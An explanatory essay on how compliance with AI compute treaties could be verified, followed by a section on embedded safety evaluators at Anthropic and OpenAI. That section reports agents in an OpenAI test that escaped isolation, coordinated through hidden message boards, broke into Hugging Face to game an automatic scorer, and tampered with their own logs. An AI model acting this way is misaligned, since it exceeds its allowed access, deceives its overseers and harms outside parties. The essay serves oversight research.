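If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a data centre with 10,000 chips would need 25 million seconds, or 289 days, to reach 10²⁶ operations. With 100,000 chips, it would need 29 days. The length of the run is the breakout time for this rule, because once the run ends, the prover has a file of weights that it can copy and take anywhere.

If inspectors visit every 30 days on known dates, at least nine visits will fall within the 289-day run, but the 29-day run could fit between two visits and be missed. The table also gives the number of random visits a year needed for a 90 per cent chance of timely detection, using the earlier formula and assuming that every visit during a run detects it. Because chips get faster with each generation, the last two columns repeat the calculation for a chip that performs 1,000 trillion useful operations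 a second.

| Chips in the run | Length, slower chip | Visits a year | Length, faster chip | Visits a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | Under 1 | 3.2 years | Under 1 |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 3 | 116 days | 7 |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 29 | 12 days | 73 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 days | 290 | 1.2 days | 726 |

With a million of the faster chips, inspectors would have to come about twice a day, and they might as well live there.

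The prover may also be able to spread a run over several sites. Harack and colleagues deliberately start from the pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to do this with little loss of efficiency. A run that would take 289 days at one data centre with 10,000 chips could then take 29 days across ten such centres. A verifier that based each site's inspection schedule only on the chips at that site would visit all ten too rarely. It should base the breakout time on all the chips the prover could link together.

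Harack and colleagues also assume that better algorithms may quickly increase what developers can do with a given amount of computation. Suppose the computation needed for a model of a given ability halves every year. After three years, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations would take 1.25 × 10²⁵, well under the limit, and 100,000 of the slower chips could produce it in less than four days. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would shorten the breakout time.

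It is also hard to say when a violation begins. On day 20 of a 29-day run, the prover has used only about 7 × 10²⁵ operations and can claim it planned to stop on day 25. The agreement could deal with this excuse by requiring a declaration for any run above 10²⁵ operations. With 100,000 chips, a run passes that level in about three days, which leaves the verifier 26 days to act before the run reaches 10²⁶.

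Discovering a violation late would still have some value. The prover needs chips to run its new model as well as to train it, so the verifier could demand that it stop running the model. But this would help only if the verifier could check what the chips were running, which is at least as hard as checking for training.

### What inspectors and sensors would see

Data centre inspections are one of ten methods that Wasil and colleagues examine. Inspectors could judge the size of a site and check that its hardware met agreed standards, but to detect an unauthorised training run they would probably need chips that log their activity. Without such logs, an inspector who visited during an unauthorised run would see working chips, just as on any other day. Resident inspectors would have the same difficulty. They would know who and what had entered or left the site, as the Americans did at Votkinsk,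 but a training run can take place without anyone or anything entering or leaving.

Measuring a site's power use reveals more about its computing than a visual inspection does. Wasil and colleagues suggest converting the site's energy use into a rough estimate of how many operations its chips have performed, but warn that such estimates may detect only large violations. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose using analogue sensors, such as power meters, to check that the work declared by the party being checked accounts for all the computing at the site.

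Even a rough measurement can be useful here. If the estimate for a site with 100,000 of the slower chips can be wrong by 5 per cent, the prover could hide the work of 5,000 chips, but those chips would need 579 days to reach 10²⁶. But the meter doesn't show whether work is training, so a prover that declared its training run as customer service would pass the test. Someone also has to check that the declarations are true.

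Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and the analogue sensors. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect that each layer, once fully developed, could verify compliance alone. They consider the use of thousands of chips for several months, which fits the 289-day run well. The same methods would have to work much faster to catch a 12-day run.

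| Method | What the verifier watches | How often | What the prover reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection visits | Number and type of chips, and any activity logs | At intervals, or daily if inspectors are resident | The layout of the site and the contents of the logs |
| Power meters | Electricity use | All the time | How busy the site is |
| Security features in chips | Each chip's record of its own work | All the time, with confidential analysis | The result of the analysis, if the chip is secure |
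| Network recorders | Data passing between chips or in and out of the site | All the time, with samples examined later | Digital fingerprints and the results for the samples |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | What employees know | At intervals, or when someone comes forward | Potentially anything an employee knows |

Governments could introduce the staff-based methods soonest, because these methods need no new technology. How well they work depends on how many people a violation involves and how loyal those people are. According to Baker and colleagues, provers will probably be able to get round the technical layers until research has made substantial progress. Their paper is a working draft that has not been formally peer reviewed, and it draws on the published literature and 18 expert interviews.

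### How many chips to check

If chips did keep reliable logs, inspectors would not have to read all of them. Suppose that 1 per cent of the chips at a site have done undeclared work. A chip picked at random has a 0.99 chance of being innocent, and the chance that n chips are all innocent is 0.99ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one guilty chip, the verifier needs

0.99ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, or about 298.

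The number of chips the verifier needs to check is almost the same whether the site has 10,000 chips or 100,000. If each check has only a 50% chance of recognising a chip used to break the agreement, the verifier needs to check about 598.

For the training rule, 298 checks are more than necessary. One per cent of 100,000 chips is 1,000, and that many of the slower chips would take nearly eight years to reach 10²⁶. To finish sooner, a prover has to use more chips, so the verifier needs fewer checks. If the run uses 10 per cent of the chips, 29 checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding it, and if it uses all of them, one check is enough.

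A run of 10²⁶ operations takes the same total chip time whether the prover uses a few chips for a long time or many for a short time, so the verifier can check at a steady average rate. At a site with 100,000 of the slower chips, a verifier that checked one random chip at random moments, on average about once every ten days, would have a 95 per cent chance of catching any such run before it ended. At a site with a million chips, it would need about one check a day.

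So the number of checks is manageable, even at the largest site in the table. The calculation assumes that an inspector who examines a chip used to break the agreement will recognise the violation, that the prover can't forge the log, and that the sample comes from a complete list of chips. Researchers who design monitoring equipment are mostly trying to make these assumptions true.

### Recording everything and examining a little

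*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes combining constant recording with occasional checks. Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents the paper as a draft for experts to correct. The design assumes, as a worst case, that the prover is a government conspiring with all its companies to cheat and that the verifier is a government that wants to steal the prover's models.

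The chips sit in groups, and each group can communicate with the outside only through monitored cables. At a site that runs finished models for customers, a group could be as small as a few hundred chips. Groups this small would hinder a forbidden run even before anyone examined a record. A group of 500 of the slower chips would need almost 16 years to reach 10²⁶, so the prover would have to link many groups through the monitored cables.

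Monitoring then proceeds in these steps.

1. A device on the cable, called a network tap, receives a copy of all the traffic. It converts each batch of data into a cryptographic commitment, the kind of short fingerprint described earlier. The tap is too simple to understand what it is recording, and it can't tell a customer's question from a file transfer.
2. The tap sends the fingerprints to the verifier and an identical copy to the prover. The prover calculates the same fingerprints from its own record of the traffic, to make sure that the tap has sent nothing else.
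3. The prover keeps the full record, or the means to reproduce it, and writes a list of what each stretch of traffic was for.
4. At some later time, the verifier chooses fingerprints at random. It sends its choice through a one-way link into a secure room inside the data centre, and the prover has to supply the matching records.
5. At least three separate computer systems in the room examine the records. The prover trusts one system, the verifier trusts another and a third party trusts the last. Each checks that the records match the fingerprints, and then repeats the calculation that the prover says it performed.
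6. If the systems agree, the result leaves the room, and both sides see it. If nothing is wrong, it may consist only of the fingerprints that the verifier asked about.

The repeated calculation in step 5 exposes a false declaration. If the prover says that its chips were answering questions when they were actually training a model, recalculating the supposed answers will not reproduce the traffic that the tap recorded. Repeating such work takes fast chips, which neither side can fully trust. A small, simple computer therefore sends them the inputs but withholds the prover's claimed answer, so that a tampered chip can't fake a match.

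A missing record, or one that doesn't match its fingerprint, counts as a failure by the prover. If the repeated calculation gives a different result, or the systems disagree, the two sides investigate. Iran withheld the IAEA's sealed recordings for years and lost little by doing so. A data-centre verifier would ask for records continually, so it would notice a refusal at the next request. Governments would still have to be willing to treat the refusal as a violation.

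People and sensors would have to protect the equipment, and Cankaya divides that work between constant monitoring and occasional inspection. People or sensors would continuously watch the perimeter, the cabling of the taps, everyone who enters, and whatever they touch. Sensors would detect suspicious radio or sound signals and send the verifier only an alarm. Inspectors would occasionally examine a random selection of the optical parts, seals and sensors, and check who had made each device. The aim is continuity of knowledge, as with the IAEA's seals and cameras.

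Some violations would be much harder to find than a training run. Cankaya also wants to detect a prover that uses an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign. If a site produced a million records in a day and 100 of them came from such a campaign, the verifier would have to examine about 30,000 records for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 100. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of pieces of work a day, and so wants to automate as much as possible.

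Screening on that scale would produce false alarms, because a stray particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory and the checking software can misjudge an unusual case. At two million checks a day, one error per million checks would mean about 730 false alarms a year. The agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every mismatch as cheating, but if it dismissed them all as faults, real cheating could go undetected. Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn which errors are normal, and agreeing on a series of increasingly revealing investigations that ends in a finding of either error or malice. The draft leaves open how to design that series.

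### When to open the records

Because the fingerprints fix the records at once, the verifier can wait to inspect them without losing evidence. The prover will often prefer a delay, because last week's records might reveal details of an unreleased model, while a rival would gain little from two-year-old records.

The verifier can't wait long to open the records, because the wait adds to its detection delay. If it opened them every three months, it could learn of a 29-day run two months after the run had ended. A delay of one week would leave about three weeks to find the violation and respond, but it would be too long at a site where a million chips could finish a run in under three days.

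One solution might be to ask different questions at different times. Within a day, the secure room could report only whether a sample of chips had been training a model or running one. The prover could wait to submit more revealing records, such as those showing how a model was built, until they had lost most of their value. The two governments would still have to agree on which questions to delay.

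The verifier can also re-examine old records with better software, so a prover that cheats today has to avoid detection by software that doesn't exist yet. Honest provers have reason to dislike this too, since they can't know what future analysis will reveal. Cankaya's design gives them some protection, because the verifier holds only fingerprints and can't analyse the records without the prover's help. The prover could reasonably ask for a date after which it may delete the records.

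### What engineers have built

Many of the parts are ordinary products. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, used 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy, timestamp and record the traffic on its network. About 100 American communications companies use a similar device for legally required wiretaps. The people who install this equipment generally trust it, but an AI treaty would need devices that two hostile governments could both trust.

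Researchers at Rice University have built a switch that removes hidden messages from network traffic, but it is programmable, and a treaty would probably need a version with its functions fixed in the circuits. According to Cankaya, nobody has made one. Another project, Verde, has obtained identical results from language models on several kinds of Nvidia chip, which matters because step 5 fails if an honest repetition gives a slightly different result. Amodo Design, an engineering firm, is studying whether taps can copy light signals reliably at data centre speeds. It has also begun experiments on filling a machine's memory with random data, to prove that nothing is hidden there.

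Nobody seems to have built the full system and had skilled attackers test it. Engineers don't yet know exactly what traffic enters and leaves an AI data centre, or how best to install the taps securely and power them. The design is also less developed for training than for running finished models, so a rule about training runs would depend on one of its less certain parts. The chips in a training run exchange enormous amounts of data, so the monitored boundary might have to enclose the whole cluster, or the taps would have to sample much faster cables.

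The cost is also uncertain. Cankaya thinks governments and companies will accept the system only if it costs less than 10 per cent of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. For a hypothetical data centre with $5 billion of equipment, those limits would be $500 million and $50 million. By comparison, the IAEA's extra monitoring in Iran cost about €10 million a year for the whole country.

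Harack and colleagues suggest a similar combination. They would put narrow-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre, verified by both sides, to run confidential checks. They judge that states could not verify rules about data centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. For a system to detect AI emergencies, their answer is only "maybe" after the same five years. These are informed judgments about equipment that does not exist yet. Nuclear verification gives reason for caution, because researchers in that field have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

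### What the monitoring could leak

Any device that continuously sends data out of a data centre could be used to steal information. A tap made by the verifier might hide stolen information in the timing of its signals or in slight changes to the light. Cankaya proposes passing the signal through the prover's equipment, which converts it to electricity and back into light and can send it on at random intervals. This removes anything hidden in the light or the timing. A copy then goes back to the verifier's device so that the verifier can check that the prover has not altered the fingerprints. The tap does not timestamp the fingerprints, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry a message.

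The secure room is more dangerous than the taps, because the verifier's programmable computers work there on model weights and customers' data. Cankaya warns that a leak of only a few bits could matter. For example, if the verifier's system gave a wrong answer on purpose, the systems would disagree and no result would leave the room, which would itself pass one bit of information to the verifier. 256 such faults would be enough to steal a 256-bit encryption key, so the two sides need to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate. However, the room might hold only three racks of equipment, which the prover can guard far more strictly than a whole data centre.

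Monitoring could also reveal a developer's schedule, even if nothing were stolen. If each fingerprint covers a fixed amount of traffic, the verifier can count fingerprints to see how busy the cables are. A change in the pattern might show that a company had stopped training a model and begun testing it with users, perhaps weeks before any announcement. A power meter could provide a similar clue. Sending the fingerprints in batches hides changes from minute to minute but not from month to month. The prover could keep the count steady by padding the traffic with meaningless data, but this would use extra bandwidth, and the verifier would have to check that the padding was meaningless.

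A government might accept that much exposure for commercial data centres but refuse it for military ones. Harack and colleagues assume that intelligence agencies and armed forces will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work. If the treaty exempted military sites, a prover with 100,000 chips at one of them could finish a forbidden run in a month.

### Chips the verifier doesn't know about

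Network taps monitor only the data centres that have them. Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips as a separate task that any complete system must also perform.

The verifier would have to look from outside. Wasil and colleagues suggest using satellites that detect heat, customs records, financial records and data from the electricity grid. They also list ways to evade these methods, such as building underground, pumping the heat into a large body of water, buying through shell companies and using older chips. A large site would be harder to hide than a small one. Assuming each chip and its cooling need 1.5 kilowatts, 100,000 chips would draw 150 megawatts, while 10,000 would draw 15.

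The alternative is to count chips as they are made and track where they go, as the IAEA did with Iran's centrifuge rotors. Wasil and colleagues include inspections of chip factories and automatic location tracking among their methods. The count would not have to be perfect, because a prover that hid 1,000 of the slower chips would need nearly eight years to reach 10²⁶ operations. But if a country had five million chips and the verifier lost track of 1 per cent of them, the missing 50,000 could finish a run of that size in 58 days. Iran's case suggests that it would be very hard to reconstruct the count for the years before tracking began, and data centres have been buying chips for years.

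### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to

In September 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Donald Trump, said on television that it would be impossible to check whether China was keeping a promise about AI. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, as quoted in Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Harack and colleagues broadly agree that compliance with rules about what happens inside data centres can't be checked now, but they think a few years of work could change that.

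The American and Chinese governments agreed later that month to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that neither has any means of verification or enforcement, and compares them to the voluntary confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which aimed to reduce the risk of misunderstandings. The incident channel was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Officials planned to discuss at talks in Shenzhen that week how to warn each other of safety problems and share methods of testing advanced systems.

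Some researchers want the two governments to go further. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use the dialogue to prepare verification measures jointly with China. On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve authors, some of them Chinese. The paper discusses how to turn broad aims into specific claims that someone can check. It groups the ways of checking them into oversight, proof and infrastructure, and treats the three as complementary. It says that these methods vary in maturity and need more research, testing, and discussion with public authorities and industry.

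No government is publicly known to have accepted continuous recording inside its AI data centres, or even regular inspections of them by a rival. Shih and colleagues also consider how the two countries could develop verification technology that both would trust. Developing the technology would be easier to accept than monitoring itself, because neither government would have to open a real data centre first. Engineers from both sides could try to defeat a tap or a secure room on a small test cluster that held no valuable models.

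## AI developers: evaluators inside the company compared with tests before release

Recorders on a data centre's cables might show how much training a company does, but not whether the resulting models are safe or whether the company keeps its own safety promises. To judge that, outsiders have to examine the models and how the company trains and uses them. Until recently, they mostly did this by testing a model shortly before its release. In autumn 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began to admit embedded evaluators for longer periods. In these arrangements the company is the prover and the evaluator is the verifier, but no law required either company to admit anyone, and each chose its own verifiers.

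### What a test before release can miss

A test before release is a periodic inspection whose date depends on the company's product schedule. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as evaluations of advanced models that confirm, or add evidence to, the company's claims about their abilities and safeguards. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for advanced models calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

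Even a thorough test before release may come too late, because a company can use a model internally long before selling it. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, argued in a January 2025 post listed in its *Updates* that testing at public release is not enough, because models can be dangerous before then. Some models are never released, and a rule that required tests only before release would not cover them. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model that it has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

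Safeguards can also fail in places that a test doesn't cover. The Next Web reported that filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. A tester who tried the public version of the model during that period could have found the filters working.

An annual audit is better suited to a lapse like that. Illinois will require annual audits of AI developers from 2028. One audit on a random day of the year would have a 92 per cent chance of falling within an eleven-month lapse, although the auditors would still have to think to check the contractors' chats. The chance is much smaller for a failure that lasts only days.

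### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, able to use a computer and take many steps without human help, in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come mostly from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

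| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-May | Agents in training begin leaving each other notes on an internal software server |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet, and around this time an OpenAI team notices the notes and some forbidden internet use |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, and staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After a second alarm, OpenAI takes the server offline |
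| 7 July | Testing resumes |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | An OpenAI monitoring tool raises an alarm |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its own agents were probably responsible |

Counting from 8 July, the detection delay was 12 days. The breakout time, from that date to the start of the break-in, was about three days. An annual audit on a random date would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of falling within those three days. The formula used earlier gives about 280 random visits a year for a 90 per cent chance, even if every visitor had recognised what was happening.

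A test before release would not have prevented the attack either. A research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release carried out most of the attack. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did go through such a test. METR published a summary of its evaluation on 26 June, the same day that agents in an internal test took control of the server where they had been exchanging notes.

OpenAI's own monitoring tools raised alarms before the attack, but the company did not stop the agents for good. In June, staff traced an alarm to the test and the agents' message board, but let the test continue. In July, they blocked the routes the agents had used, but the managers responsible for incidents did not realize how significant the messages were. OpenAI now accepts that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

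An outsider might therefore have been most useful before July. An evaluator who talked in June to the team that noticed the forbidden internet use could have asked why similar tests were still running. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, alleges that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If he is right, a resident evaluator would have had many chances to notice a pattern, and even an annual auditor might have found some of the earlier cases in the files.

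That depends on whether the files are reliable. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes a large effort by the agents to tamper with the logs of their own actions. In October METR urged companies to treat the tools that record AI systems' actions as critical to security. An AI evaluator has to consider that the model might alter the records without the operator's knowledge, whereas a nuclear inspector has to worry that the operator will alter them.

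OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to study the agents' behaviour afterwards. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the researchers found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Reuters reported that OpenAI had first planned on two days, and that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after pointing out gaps.

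Three people worked for six days on about 1,300 transcripts, or about 72 per person per day. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Even so, the three reviewers corrected a common account of the attack on Hugging Face. The agents that carried it out already had a way to produce answers to the test without solving the problems. They attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board took part in the attack.

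### METR at Anthropic

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and on 15 October Anthropic announced its terms for doing this with METR. Reuters reported that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. UA.News reported in *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues.

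METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text. Readers at least know that something is missing and whether METR thinks it matters.

Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is the only evaluator in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will see more than SecureBio does and have publication rights similar to METR's.

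METR does not accept payment for its work with companies, according to its *Featured Research*, although Anthropic, OpenAI and others have given it access to models and let it use them for free. By August 2026 it had raised commitments of around $71 million from other sources in six months. Anthropic could therefore end METR's access to its models but could not cut off METR's income.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

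Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's commitment to give evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for a first phase. Most of the published terms in the table come from the announcements as quoted by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz. In the industry, "alignment" refers to whether a model does what its developers intend.

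| Assessor | What it examines | Length | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, with a team of six | Two reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | No length announced | Findings, after redaction of confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Nothing about internal-only models |
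| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | No length announced | Some lessons, though its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

Although its assignment is narrow, Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide unreleased models, saved copies from different points in training, training data and records of behaviour that its monitors have flagged. Evaluators would rarely receive most of this material for a test before release.

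The restrictions on Apollo are also substantial. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, and that it selects the employees whom Apollo may interview. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) Apollo can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and explain how redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

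Critics say this falls well short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz points out that the assessors have no access to the company's internal chat and that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who recently left OpenAI, said he had watched outside assessors bargain for small improvements in access when Altman had already promised much more. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed.

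OpenAI responds that each assessor gets the access its evaluation requires. It says it wants to balance deep access with security and confidentiality, that there are no agreed standards yet for embedded work, and that longer engagements will follow. It also presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed with President Donald Trump in September. The accord calls for independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work.

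Judging by the published terms, the critics are right about the promise. An employee can look into a subject that nobody assigned, which OpenAI's assessors mostly can't do. For example, an assessor would need to meet the team that noticed forbidden internet use in May, but wouldn't know to ask for them. However, a specialist who spends four months on one question with unreleased models may learn more about that question than a resident evaluator who has to follow the whole company.

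### How continuous the new arrangements are

METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to continuous monitoring, because the team has a general subject and can follow events as they happen. But how soon the team learns of a problem depends on Anthropic's own monitoring. A resident evaluator at OpenAI who relied on what the staff knew would have learned of the July attack no sooner than they did, 12 days after it began. To learn of problems sooner, evaluators have to examine the raw logs themselves or test whether the company's alarms work.

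METR has tested monitoring systems at both Anthropic and OpenAI. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents, and METR (2026) reported several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched. None severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report on the model concerned. In October METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, conducted with a Redwood researcher, that also found new vulnerabilities. Although these exercises were short, fixes to the monitoring systems remain useful after the evaluators leave.

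OpenAI's programme is closer to a series of long inspections than to continuous monitoring. Transluce will visit for six weeks and may return the next year. METR will study a single training run in depth, so a problem in the next run would be outside its assignment. Goodfire's work could cover training fairly continuously, but it mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, so outsiders may learn little from it.

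Security specialists disagree about whether six people are enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag. He expects the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents and warns that some things will go unreviewed. John Strand, another security specialist quoted in the article, called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

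Six people working 220 days a year provide 1,320 person-days. That is more than the OPCW used at each American chemical weapons plant in 2023 (about 857), and nearly three times the 450 person-days that the IAEA may spend on routine inspection at a small plutonium plant. But those inspectors knew what they were counting, whereas an AI company's work changes every week, so METR has to spend much of its effort deciding what to look at.

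Sampling can help with the volume of transcripts. A random sample of about 300 agent transcripts would probably reveal a problem that occurred in 1 per cent of them, but it would have only a 3 per cent chance of revealing one that occurred in one transcript out of 10,000. Six people can therefore find out whether bad behaviour is common, but they will probably miss a rare event unless a monitoring tool or an employee points them to it. They would also need a complete set of transcripts to sample from, which the METR and Redwood researchers did not have on their first visits to OpenAI.

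Neither programme has yet produced much that the public can judge. On 20 October and 5 November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, but it describes both as external reviews, not work by its embedded team. If Apollo started in mid-November, its four months will end in mid-March 2027.

METR also criticised Anthropic before it had staff at the company. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. For that review, Anthropic showed METR five passages it had removed from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. A periodic review can thus produce useful criticism when the company cooperates, but an embedded team is more valuable when the problem is something the company has not thought to write down.

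### Trade secrets and the power to publish

Companies worry that evaluators will take valuable methods to their rivals, much as governments worried that arms inspectors would spy. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as the 5th, although Amodei had said in September that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic's position appeared to have softened by the 8th. Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

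Leaks are a plausible risk, since METR works inside both companies. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys earlier in 2026 and later probed its public systems, although the key was for publicly available models and METR believes no sensitive information was lost. The companies have discussed having their own staff watch the evaluators at work, and barring an evaluator from working at two companies at the same time. However, employees may speak less freely with a colleague from management in the room, and few organisations have the skill to do this work, so a ban on working at two companies would force each of them to choose one.

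Some of the information that companies most want to protect also bears on safety. For example, how a company trains its models may be both its main advantage over competitors and the best explanation of why a model misbehaves. Redaction can't fully solve this problem because it only shows readers that information is missing, so the right to dispute a redaction in public is important.

Evaluators also have a reason to hold back. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack, and said that OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they had noted. But they told readers that the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgments in writing and editing the report. METR likewise acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several companies, that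 its need for good relations had affected how readily it resisted redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend.

These admissions are to METR's credit, and they also show that an evaluator can feel this pressure without spending years in a company. The Hugging Face investigation took only six days, but METR felt the pressure because it would need the company's permission to come back. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter asking that evaluators control their own findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation.

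### The comparison with banks and nuclear plants

Anthropic compares METR's position to that of bank examiners, whom American regulators station permanently in the largest banks. Krell thinks the comparison weakens the company's case, because large banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. The legal difference is at least as important. A bank can't choose its examiner or refuse to be examined, and a regulator that finds a serious problem can order the bank to fix it.

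The resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants are closer to METR in number. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has usually stationed about two at each site, supported by visiting specialists. Federal regulations require the plant's owner to give them office space and the same immediate access as regular employees. Anthropic has promised METR something similar, but could withdraw it. The regulations also forbid plant staff to warn each other that an inspector has arrived, whereas OpenAI will know in advance which of its employees Apollo will interview.

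Because inspectors can become too familiar with the people they oversee, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long limited a resident inspector's stay at one plant, normally to seven years. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor who reviewed bank supervision for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that its staff were too deferential to the banks they supervised. One employee told him that examiners had started seeing things the bank's way within weeks. This evidence is anecdotal and comes from one institution, but it suggests that rotation every few years may come too late to preserve an examiner's independence. A second team that reviews the residents' work from outside would be a better protection, and Anthropic's lower tiers could provide one if those evaluators gained the right to publish freely.

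Neither METR nor Apollo can halt a training run or a test, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a reactor to shut down. When OpenAI's staff decided on 27 June to let the agents' test continue, an embedded evaluator who disagreed could have argued with them and later published the disagreement, but the test would have continued unless OpenAI reversed the decision.
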